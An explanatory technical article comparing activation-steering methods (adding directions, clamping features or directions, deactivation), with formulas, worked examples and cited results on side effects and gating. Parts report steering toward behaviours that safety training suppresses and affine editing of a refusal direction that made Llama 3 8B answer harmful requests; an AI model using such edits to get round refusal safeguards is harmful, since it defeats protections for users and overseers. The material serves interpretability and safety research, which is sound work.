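# Adding, clamping and deactivating: how three ways of steering a language model differ in effect and side effect

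## What is being changed: activations, directions, features and neurons

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. The weights, which are set in training, don't change, so turning off the edit restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the better-known methods of fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. It traces the idea to early image generators and to a 2017 experiment in which holding one unit of a text model at a fixed value pushed its writing towards a chosen sentiment.

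Researchers steer a language model in three main ways. They add the same amount to its activations at every token, clamp a quantity at a chosen value, or deactivate a unit by setting it to zero. Each operation can change the behaviour it targets but tends to change other things too. Comparing them requires some knowledge of the parts of the model they act on.

### The residual stream and its neurons

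A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors (lists of numbers) for each one. These vectors and the individual numbers in them are called activations. The most important is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of a token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks read from the stream through a linear map and add their results back to it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steers four mid-sized models whose residual streams are 3,584 or 4,096 numbers wide and run through 28 or 32 layers.

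Layers only add to the stream, so whatever enters it stays until a later layer cancels it. An edit halfway up the model therefore reaches every layer above. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

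A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block, which typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the simplest design, a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

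Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the stream after a rescaling step, g is the gate vector, u is the linear input vector, and Swish is a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises almost in a straight line for large positive ones. The second factor can be negative, and then the neuron subtracts its output vector. Setting a neuron to zero when its activation was −2 thus puts two output vectors' worth back into the stream.

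A neuron can also write a different direction from the one it detects. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to write a direction similar to one they detect, while those in later layers tend to write its opposite. Switching off a neuron that writes the opposite direction can strengthen what it responds to. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason much steering work does not target individual neurons.

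### Directions

Even if single coordinates of the stream mean little, a concept may correspond to a direction, a unit vector v in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to such directions. Ostermann and colleagues treat it as an approximation that may fail for some concepts or layers, and argue that steering needs only enough linear structure for edits to have predictable effects.

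The reading of a direction v at a token is the dot product v · h, where h is the token's residual stream vector. The reading can be positive, zero or negative. The projection of h onto v, (v · h)v, is the part of h that lies along v. Subtracting it from h leaves a vector perpendicular to v, so the reading becomes zero.

The usual recipe for finding v is difference in means. Raj took prompts with two opposed answers, for instance 900 of them for sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear), recorded the stream at the position of each answer, and averaged the differences:

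d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here h⁺ᵢ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ᵢ from the one that shows its opposite. Subtracting them cancels what they have in common but keeps every regular difference, so if the flattering examples are also longer, d reflects length as well as flattery. Dividing d by its norm gives a direction, and multiplying that direction by a chosen strength gives a steering vector.

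Even a perfectly chosen direction has neighbours. In the model of superposition that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review, an activation vector is a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present: h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more concepts than that must let some of them overlap, and a reading along the first direction (with all directions of length one) then comes out as

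w₁ · h = f₁ + Σ fⱼ(w₁ · wⱼ), summed over all j other than 1

The second term is interference. The same overlap also affects edits, because pushing an activation along w₁ changes its reading along every direction that is not perpendicular to w₁.

### Features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull such overlapping concepts apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with about 34 million units. Each unit is a feature. Its encoder computes the reading,

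fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from all the readings together:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ

The vector eᵢ is used to read the feature from h, and the decoder vector dᵢ is used to write it into ĥ. Training makes ĥ resemble h while penalising large readings, so that few features are active at once. In each of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, fewer than 300 were active per token on average. These features are distinct from individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from their smallest autoencoder, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

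The cut-off at zero lets an encoder suppress interference that a plain projection would pick up. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a cut-off recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. One fault of encoders, which Templeton and colleagues note, is that the penalty on large readings makes nonzero readings systematically too low.

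The larger difficulty for steering is the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to about a third outside the reconstruction. Suppose an experimenter sets feature i to a value c and hands the model the decoder's new output in place of h. The model then loses ε at every token, whatever happens to the feature. Adding ε back avoids this. All the other terms cancel, and what remains is

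h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

with everything the autoencoder failed to capture still in place. An experiment that drops ε has made two edits, and a side effect could come from either.

### One formula for the three operations

That last expression generalises. Write r(h) for the reading before the edit and w for the vector that the edit writes. Then adding, clamping and deactivation are all cases of

h′ = h + (c − λ r(h))w

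The bracket is the push: how far the edit moves the activations along w.

Adding is the case λ = 0, where every token gets the same push c regardless of its reading. Clamping is the case λ = 1, where the push moves the reading to c. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum reading, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Deactivation is clamping with c = 0, so the push reduces the reading to zero.

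| Unit | Reading r | Vector written w |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | v · h, of either sign | v itself |
| Feature | the encoder's output, never below zero | the decoder vector |
| Neuron | the neuron's activation, of either sign if gated | the output vector |

Deactivating a direction is called directional ablation. The formula also covers other common edits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists replacing an activation with its average (mean ablation), which is λ = 1 with c set to the average reading, and multiplying it by a factor s, which is c = 0 with λ = 1 − s. Deactivation is clamping to zero. Zero is the usual state of a sparse feature, but it can be an unusual value for a direction or a gated neuron, whose average reading may be far from zero.

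The units differ in ways the formula doesn't show. After clamping a direction, measuring it again gives exactly c, because v · v = 1. After clamping a feature, running the encoder again on h′ can give a value other than c, because different vectors read and write the feature. A neuron's value is read from the stream before the MLP block, but the change is added to the stream after the block.

The formula also covers only one token at one layer, and published methods differ in which tokens and layers they change. The *SteeringSafety* benchmark (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applies directional ablation to all tokens, at the input of every layer and again at the attention and MLP outputs. It applies one of its adding methods at a single layer, and only to tokens after the user's instruction. A difference in results between these two methods may therefore come from where they are applied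 rather than from the operation.

Two tokens are enough to show how the pushes diverge. Let the reading be 1 at the first token and 6 at the second.

| Operation | First token (reading 1) | Second token (reading 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 4 | push +4, new reading 5 | push +4, new reading 10 |
| Clamping at 5 | push +4, new reading 5 | push −1, new reading 5 |
| Deactivation | push −1, new reading 0 | push −6, new reading 0 |

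Adding and clamping make the same change at the first token. At the second, adding turns the concept up, but clamping at 5 turns it down because its activation was already above 5, even though an experimenter might well choose that value to turn the concept up. Adding keeps the gap of 5 between the two tokens, while clamping and deactivation both remove it, along with any information later layers could have used from that difference.

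### Side effects

The target effect is the change in behaviour that the edit is meant to cause. Any other change it causes is a side effect, and researchers measure three kinds.

One side effect is damaged text, which may be repetitive, incoherent or never-ending. Raj, who steered by adding, found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose by 6.63% on average. When the models wrote freely at the same strengths, some answers were still running after 4,096 tokens, all of them from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models.

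Steering can also reduce a model's other abilities. Raj chose steering strengths that would lower scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 3 percentage points. Yet accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not covered by that limit, fell by 10.24 points on average. He used only 64 GSM8K questions, and just 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop, so the average is better evidence than any single case. Anthropic tested 29 features and reports a "sweet spot", a range of strengths within which steering does not affect other abilities. Beyond that range they can decline, in some cases until the model is unusable.

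The third kind, changes in unrelated behaviour, is harder to notice because the text still reads well. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added directions to three models at strengths that left the text intact, and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant link, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median link moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Siu and colleagues call such changes entanglement and found them substantial under every method they tried, including both adding and ablation. Steering against hallucination, for example, shifted political answers to the right in some cases and to the left in others.

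Overlap between directions accounts for part of this. If a second concept's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with w, every change along w changes that concept's reading by 0.3 times as much. In the two-token example, adding raises the second concept's reading by 1.2 at both tokens. Clamping raises it by 1.2 at the first token and lowers it by 0.3 at the second. Deactivation lowers it by 0.3 at the first token and by 1.8 at the second.

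Two directions overlap equally whichever one is used for steering, but the measured side effects often depend on which is used. Among the pairs of behaviours where Ong and colleagues found that steering towards each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, so the later layers' processing of the edited stream must produce much of each side effect.

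The layers after the edit receive only the edited activations, so a shift of +4 along a given vector at a given token is the same input to them whether it came from adding or clamping. If all three operations move the activations along the same vector, why do their side effects differ?

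## Adding a direction: the same push at every token

The three methods differ in effect and side effect because they spread their pushes differently over a text. Adding a direction pushes every token equally hard, including tokens where the concept is irrelevant or its reading is already high. Its side effects come partly from this uniformity and partly from the size of the push needed to change what the model writes.

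### From a chosen layer to changed text

Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. Rimsky and colleagues soon developed contrastive activation addition, which takes the difference between the mean activations on two sets of contrasting prompts and adds it at every token after the user's prompt.

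An experimenter has to choose a direction, a layer, the token positions and a strength. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) steered seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters at every token, at a layer three-quarters of the way up the model. They computed directions for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment as differences in mean activations over 256 pairs of texts.

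Here u is the unit direction and α is the strength. The model runs as usual up to the chosen layer, where the edit replaces the activation h with h + αu, and the later layers run on the result. The model then scores every possible next token, selects one, and repeats the process with the same αu. Each new token also depends on the text already generated under steering, so the effects of the pushes can build up as the text grows.

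Part of the push affects the output directly. The final stream still contains αu, and the score of a vocabulary item t is the dot product of that stream with an output vector wₜ. Apart from a final rescaling, adding αu therefore adds α(wₜ · u) to the score of t at every position. This would raise the scores of the same words everywhere even if the edit did not change what later layers compute. All other effects of the push go through those layers.

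### Length and angle

Adding αu changes the length of the activation vector as well as its angle to u. The new squared length is

|h + αu|² = |h|² + 2α(u · h) + α²

The length matters because each block rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. The push doesn't change the part of h at right angles to u, but after rescaling, that part is |h| / |h + αu| times the size it would have been without the push. So if the push lengthens the vector, the block receives a smaller version of everything in it except the concept.

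Take a token with |h| = 15 whose activation is at right angles to u, so that its reading is zero.

| Strength α | New length | Turn towards u | Everything else, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 16.8 | 27° | 0.89 of its size |
| 15 | 21.2 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 30 | 33.5 | 63° | 0.45 |

A concept whose direction has no overlap with u still loses 29% of its reading at α = 15, so choosing a cleaner direction can't prevent this kind of side effect. The target effect also has diminishing returns. Doubling α from 15 to 30 raises the target concept's share of the rescaled vector only from 0.71 to 0.89, and cuts what remained of everything else by more than a third.

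Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognise their concepts from the activations. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the classifier was right 92.5% of the time with the full vectors, 92.4% with vectors rescaled to length one, and 53.4% with the lengths alone, which is close to guessing. The pattern was the same for the other models and concepts. The concepts therefore lie almost entirely in the angle, which suggests that the turn steers the model rather than the change in length.

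To measure the side effects of the turn, they rotated each activation until its cosine with u (the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length one) reached a set value. They then either kept the original length or multiplied it by a constant. In the averages below, the turn is given for a token whose activation starts at right angles to u, and the task score measures the target effect at the original length.

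| Cosine with u | Turn | Change in task score (points) | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | +1.6 | × 1.10 | × 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | +6.0 | × 1.71 | × 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | +6.7 | × 7.98 | × 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | +3.5 | × 151.8 | × 83.5 |

The range of usable strengths can be narrow. Increasing the turn from 17 to 30 degrees added less than one point of target effect and more than quadrupled perplexity. By 44 degrees, about the turn that α = 15 causes in the worked example, half of the gain was gone and the models could hardly predict ordinary text.

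Making the vectors 20% longer nearly halved the perplexity at the largest turn and changed the task score by at most 1.4 points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity to hold both the concept and the rest of the context. A simpler explanation may be that the next block removes the extra length before it computes anything, but adds its output to the full-length vector. An output of a given size changes a longer vector less.

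Length mattered much less for ordinary adding than when every token was set to the same cosine. Shrinking each vector back to its original length after adding made little difference to either the target effect or perplexity. The reason for this contrast is unclear, but it may be the first token of a text, whose activation vector is extremely long in the Llama and Qwen models. A fixed push hardly turns a vector that long, whereas forcing it to the same cosine as the others turns it a great deal. Consistent with this, a third method, which rotates all tokens by a fixed angle without changing their length, raised perplexity much more at high strengths than adding and then restoring the length did.

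### What else the push moves

The rescaling weakens all other concepts by the same factor, but overlap with u affects some far more than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, put a number on this. If f is the direction of some other concept and x the activation after the edit, the reading of f changes by f · (x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the other concepts:

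E[(f · (x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. For adding, before any rescaling, x − h is αu and the damage comes to α² uᵀΣu. Doubling the strength quadruples it.

Nobody has a list of all the concepts in a model, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the activations themselves, as the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. The quantity uᵀΣu is then the average squared component of the activations along u, so by this measure a push is most disruptive along directions where ordinary activations are already large. An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva supports this over the opposite possibility, that a model tolerates changes best where its activations vary most. With length and cosine held fixed, they turned the remainder of each activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Turning it towards random directions raised perplexity by 15 to 21%, and turning it towards directions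 of high variance raised it by 32 to 43%, though they tried only two directions of each kind.

On Qwen2.5 14B, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations below −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because each plot shows the same methods at different strengths. A stronger push increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the edit's size would correlate with accuracy.

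A better test of the measure is whether minimising it helps. Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, searches for the vector with the least collateral damage among those with the original length and the required cosine with u. They steered four models towards a behaviour that safety training suppresses. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the direction strongly enough to succeed 30 to 40% of the time lowered benchmark performance by 10 to 20%. COAST matched the success rate of adding, with up to 20% better accuracy. But a plain rotation towards u, which doesn't use Σ, did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over strengths, the two methods' success rates differed by at most 2.1 points in every model, and their accuracies by at most 0.4 points.

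So the weighting of other concepts contributes little to COAST's advantage over adding. Rotation preserves length and gives each token a different push, while adding does neither, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Rotation also isn't always gentler than adding, since all the very high perplexities in the table above came from rotating.

### How large a push has to be

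*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a steering vector made from examples of a behaviour puts the model into the state it would have reached if it had shown that behaviour on its own. The two test tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model.

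Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a question. Shih and colleagues made a second version in which they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer on the shuffled version by editing the activations of the last prompt token. To set a scale, they copied in that token's activations from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every layer above, and defined the resulting gain in the right answer's log-probability, relative to an alternative answer, as 1. The table gives averages over 64 new prompts per model.

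| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural change at that layer is the distance between the activations on the shuffled prompt and on the correct one. The steering vector was 77 times as long as this distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked well at those sizes but had almost no effect at the natural size. Copying in the activation that the vector was supposed to imitate didn't work either. The steering vector therefore does not recreate the model's normal state at that layer.

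The test shows how far beyond the normal range a successful push can be, at least in one strongly steerable task and one layer per model. The figures don't show that the response to size is non-linear. If the effect were proportional to size, cutting the vector to a 77th of its size would leave an effect of 0.544 / 77, or 0.007, which matches the figure for Qwen. The figure for Llama was about half the proportional value.

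At such sizes, the direction may matter less than expected. Shih and colleagues scaled four other vectors to the same length as the steering vector. In Llama, none had an effect above 0.085. In Qwen, three of them, including a steering vector for a different task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, more than the original steering vector, and a random direction reached 0.175. Without comparison vectors of equal length, researchers could mistake a general disturbance for control over a concept.

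Shih and colleagues also compared adding a steering vector with a smaller, more targeted edit. They trained a Qwen model to follow a small puzzle and write down its state after each move. Changing 16 dimensions of the stream at the token for the current state made the model apply the next move to the altered state 80% of the time. Adding a steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time. The vector's push was 2.19 times as large, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay within those 16 dimensions. The rest changed other parts of the stream, where it could cause side effects.

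### Why later layers respond unevenly to size

Because of the gated neurons described earlier, a larger push can have a different effect, not just a stronger one. Suppose a neuron's gate input, g · x, is −1 at some token, and g · u is 0.1. Ignoring the rescaling, a push of 7.5 raises the gate input to −0.25, a push of 15 to 0.5 and a push of 30 to 2. Swish gives −0.27 before the edit and −0.11, 0.31 and 1.76 after these pushes. The gate is therefore close to zero at 7.5, and doubling the push from 15 to 30 makes it more than five times as large. Other neurons have different thresholds, so each strength switches on a different set.

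Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model for four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own strength, and adding the vector at that strength produces that task and none of the others. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. The first result contradicts the idea that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and the second contradicts the idea that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

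Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting their numbers step by step until they did what he wanted. An obvious objection is that a difference in means taken from real examples may never behave so strangely. Hewitt replies that averages of high-dimensional activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors generally steer better with less damage, and that anyone who wants to exclude his vectors as unnatural should define the term. He accepts that some directions may be linear.

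The objection still has some force, because Hewitt's vectors show that such behaviour is possible in ordinary language models but provide little evidence of how often it occurs when nobody has trained for it. They do undermine the common shortcut of measuring side effects at one strength and assuming that half the strength will have half of them.

### Tokens that did not need the push

Suppose we want to make a model less toxic. Most tokens in most texts have nothing to do with toxicity, yet adding a direction turns their activations as far as it turns those in the middle of an insult. At the unrelated tokens there is no toxicity to reduce, but the push still shrinks everything else in the vector and shifts every overlapping concept.

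After rescaling, the push shrinks the rest of the vector most at tokens that already show the desired concept and so need the push least. Suppose three tokens of length 15 have readings of −9, 0 and 9, and we add 7.5 to each. The formula for length gives new lengths of 12.1, 16.8 and 20.4. After rescaling, everything at right angles to u grows by 24% at the first token, shrinks by 11% at the second and shrinks by 26% at the third.

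The turn varies too. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the strength that would bring a token of length r, with a cosine of c to begin with, to a chosen cosine γ:

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

To reach a cosine of 0.5, vectors of length 15 with starting cosines of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 need pushes of 12.8, 8.7 and 3.8. Any single value of α therefore overshoots at some tokens and falls short at others. The same push also turns longer vectors less. A push of 7.5 turns a vector perpendicular to the direction by 37 degrees if its length is 10, but by only 21 degrees if its length is 20. Across generated tokens, the standard deviation of vector length was between 11 and 21% of the mean in the six instruction-tuned models and 90% in the one base model.

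### Gating: withholding the push

If many tokens don't need the push, one remedy is to leave them alone. A gate is a factor g(h), usually between 0 and 1, that the model computes from the current activation and that multiplies the strength:

h′ = h + α g(h) v

Here v is the steering vector, which need not have length one. The CAST method sets g to 1 when the activation lines up well enough with a separate "condition" direction, and to 0 otherwise. DSAS trains a probe to detect the unwanted behaviour and uses its output as g, so the push can be partial.

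Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, apply the same reasoning to the individual coordinates of the stream. When a token gate opens, the whole vector goes in, including entries for coordinates that carry no information about the concept or whose values are already where the experimenter wants them. GAPS blocks those entries with two further gates:

h′ = h + α g(h) (m ⊙ v)

where m is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of m is 1 only if its coordinate passes both gates.

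Fereidouni and colleagues fix the separability gate in advance. For each coordinate, they estimate the probability that a random example of the unwanted behaviour has a higher value than a random example of the wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means the coordinate separates the two no better than chance. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep only coordinates whose probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

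The posterior gate changes from token to token. It uses two bell curves per coordinate, one fitted to the wanted examples and one to the unwanted examples, and allows the push only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted curve.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested the gates on two small models. They looked for the strength that most reduced the unwanted behaviour without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the probability of correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 3%. One task was to reduce toxic continuations. The other was to keep a model from mentioning a given concept, such as football or clouds, and they averaged its results over seven concepts.

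| Method | Toxic texts, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic texts, Qwen 3 1.7B | Concept mentions, Gemma | Concept mentions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 65% | 67% |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68% | 66% |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53% | 59% |

Concept mentions are relative to the unsteered model. Both token gates balanced toxicity against perplexity better than ungated adding did, which supports the view that much of the uniform push is wasted. The coordinate gates did better than the token gates in every column, though only modestly for concept mentions in Qwen. The 0.48% result comes from the best of several strengths, chosen after all of them were measured, so a strength fixed beforehand might do somewhat worse.

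Most of the improvement comes from the posterior gate. Used alone, it did better than the separability gate in seven of the eight combinations of model, token gate and task. On Gemma with DSAS, toxicity fell to 1.26% using the posterior gate and 2.06% using the separability gate. So pushing coordinates that already have suitable values seems to do more harm than pushing irrelevant ones.

Gating single coordinates works even if no coordinate of the stream means anything by itself, because a direction usually has non-zero entries in many coordinates, and each of those coordinates can differ slightly between toxic and harmless text. But blocking some entries of v changes its direction, and the posterior gate blocks different entries at different tokens. The edit no longer follows one direction through the text, so one can no longer use a list of the concepts that overlap with v to predict which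 ones the edit will disturb.

The gates also have to detect correctly when the unwanted behaviour is present. The posterior gate assigns equal prior probability to wanted and unwanted text, even though nearly all text is harmless in most uses. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a lower prior for unwanted text in such cases, which would make the gate open less often, but they did not test one.

When the gate is open, a coordinate just past the point where the two curves cross receives the same push as one far beyond it. The strength of the push can instead vary continuously with the activation. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed a change that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to the weights of a small Qwen model to stop it from repeating itself in mathematics problems. They showed that the change amounts to a push along one fixed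 direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Keeping that direction but training a separate vector to set the strength improved the results further.

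## Clamping: fixing a feature or direction at a set value

Clamping adds a different amount at each token, equal to the difference between a chosen target and the current measured value. It adds nothing to a token already at the target. The drawback is that every adjustment depends on a measurement, which can be wrong.

### Clamping a feature

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at every token, in four steps:

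1. Run the encoder on the activation h to get the readings of all features, and keep the reconstruction error ε = h − ĥ.
2. Replace the reading of feature i with the target c and leave the other readings alone.
3. Run the decoder on the altered list of readings.
4. Add back ε and pass the result to the next layer.

The decoder's output is a sum with one term per feature, so the replacement changes only one term, and the edit reduces to the formula given earlier:

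h′ = ĥ + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ + ε = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

One row of the encoder and one decoder vector would give the same result as the whole autoencoder.

Clamping a feature thus adds its decoder vector at a strength recomputed for each token. Where the feature is inactive, fᵢ(h) is zero and clamping adds c dᵢ, exactly as adding at strength c does. This is the case on nearly all tokens. In the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, which had about a million features, the average feature was active on fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000.

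Clamping a feature at a high target is nearly the same as adding a fixed amount, because the feature's original reading makes relatively little difference to the size of the push. Templeton and colleagues measured targets in multiples of a feature's maximum, the highest reading it reached on the autoencoder's training data. In the best-known example of clamping, they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, so the push was between 9 and 10 times the maximum at any token with a reading in the normal range. For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a model with this feature turned up, in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration. When Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", as he reported in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

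### Clamping a direction

The two operations differ more for a plain direction, which has a non-zero reading at almost every token. Clamping a direction v at c removes the part of h that lies along v and puts back a fixed amount:

h′ = h − (v · h)v + cv = h + (c − v · h)v

The new reading is exactly c, so clamping again gives a push of c − c = 0 and changes nothing more.

Clamping a feature to the same value a second time can change the activations again. Suppose the feature's encoder and decoder vectors have a dot product of 0.8, the target is 5, and the encoder's sum at some token is −2, which the cut-off turns into a reading of 0. The first clamp adds 5 times the decoder vector, which raises the sum to −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2. The reading is now 2, so a second clamp would add another 3 times the decoder vector.

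Experimenters often edit several layers, which affects adding and clamping differently. Adding 4 along the same direction at each of eight layers adds a total of 32 to the residual stream. Clamping that direction to the same value at all eight layers makes the full change at the first layer, and the later clamps only correct whatever the layers in between have changed.

Clamping also changes the length of the activation vector differently from adding. The new squared length is |h|² − (v · h)² + c². The table compares adding 7.5 with clamping at 7.5 for the same three tokens as before, whose vectors have length 15 and readings of −9, 0 and 9. "Everything else" is the part of the vector at right angles to v, after the next block rescales the vector.

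| Reading | Push, adding | Everything else, adding | Push, clamping | Everything else, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | +7.5 | +24% | +16.5 | +6% |
| 0 | +7.5 | −11% | +7.5 | −11% |
| 9 | +7.5 | −26% | −1.5 | +6% |

Clamping disturbs the unrelated part of the vector less than adding does at the two outer tokens. But it moves the first token more than twice as far, and any concept whose direction overlaps with v moves in proportion. Its side effects are concentrated at the tokens furthest from the target.

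### Floors, ceilings and negative targets

A two-sided clamp turns a concept down where it is already strong, which an experimenter who wants more of the concept has no reason to do. A one-sided clamp avoids this by moving readings in only one direction, up for a floor and down for a ceiling. A range raises low readings and lowers high ones, but leaves those in between unchanged. The last two columns show the pushes at readings of 1 and 6.

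| Variant | Does nothing when | Reading 1 | Reading 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided clamp at 5 | the reading is exactly 5 | +4 | −1 |
| Floor at 5 | the reading is 5 or more | +4 | 0 |
| Ceiling at 5 | the reading is 5 or less | 0 | −1 |
| Range from 2 to 5 | the reading is between 2 and 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Clamp at −5 | the reading is −5 (impossible for a feature) | −6 | −11 |
| Reset to a reference level of 3 | the reading is exactly 3 | +2 | −3 |

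A sparse feature is inactive on nearly every token, so a ceiling above zero rarely changes its activation, while a floor above zero raises it on nearly every token.

A negative target is ordinary for a direction, but no text gives a feature an activation of −5. Clamping a feature to that value still works, and the decoder then subtracts five times the feature's decoder vector from the residual stream. Unlike deactivation, this changes tokens where the feature was inactive.

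Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that responds to errors in code to both positive and negative values. When they gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to a large positive value, it invented an error message. When they gave it faulty code and used a large negative value, it predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. If they also ended the prompt with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the prompt. Researchers have since tried to remove knowledge from models using negative clamping.

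### Resetting to a reference level

Choosing a value to clamp to requires knowing what different readings mean. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object to the assumption that a reading of zero means a concept is absent. Typical activations lie far from the origin, and models typically show some level of most behaviours. Suppose readings along a refusal direction average 30 when a model refuses and 20 when it complies. Setting the reading to zero then moves a complying model's activations by about 20, twice the difference between the two averages, to a region they may never otherwise reach.

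Their method, affine concept editing, takes the zero point from examples. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the mean activations on examples with and without the behaviour, d = μ⁺ − μ⁻ their difference, and v the unit direction along d. The edit is

h′ = h − (v · h)v + (v · μ⁻)v + αd

This is a clamp with the target c = v · μ⁻ + α|d|. At α = 0 the reading equals the average without the behaviour, and at α = 1 it equals the average with the behaviour. Marshall and colleagues derived the formula by requiring only these two conditions, which determine both the reference level and the length of d. In the example, α = 0 sets the reading to 20 and α = 1 sets it to 30.

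Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in ten models, at all tokens and at one layer near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, α = 0 made the model answer both a harmful and a harmless request, and α = 1 made it refuse both. They call this standardised steering, meaning that α determines the behaviour whatever the prompt. Adding cannot guarantee this, because the result still depends on the starting value along the direction. Control was imperfect, since the prompt had almost no effect in this model only when α was −0.5 or 1.5, somewhat beyond the averages at 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the edit leaves some information about refusal in place. A more elaborate method of erasing that information often gave worse results.

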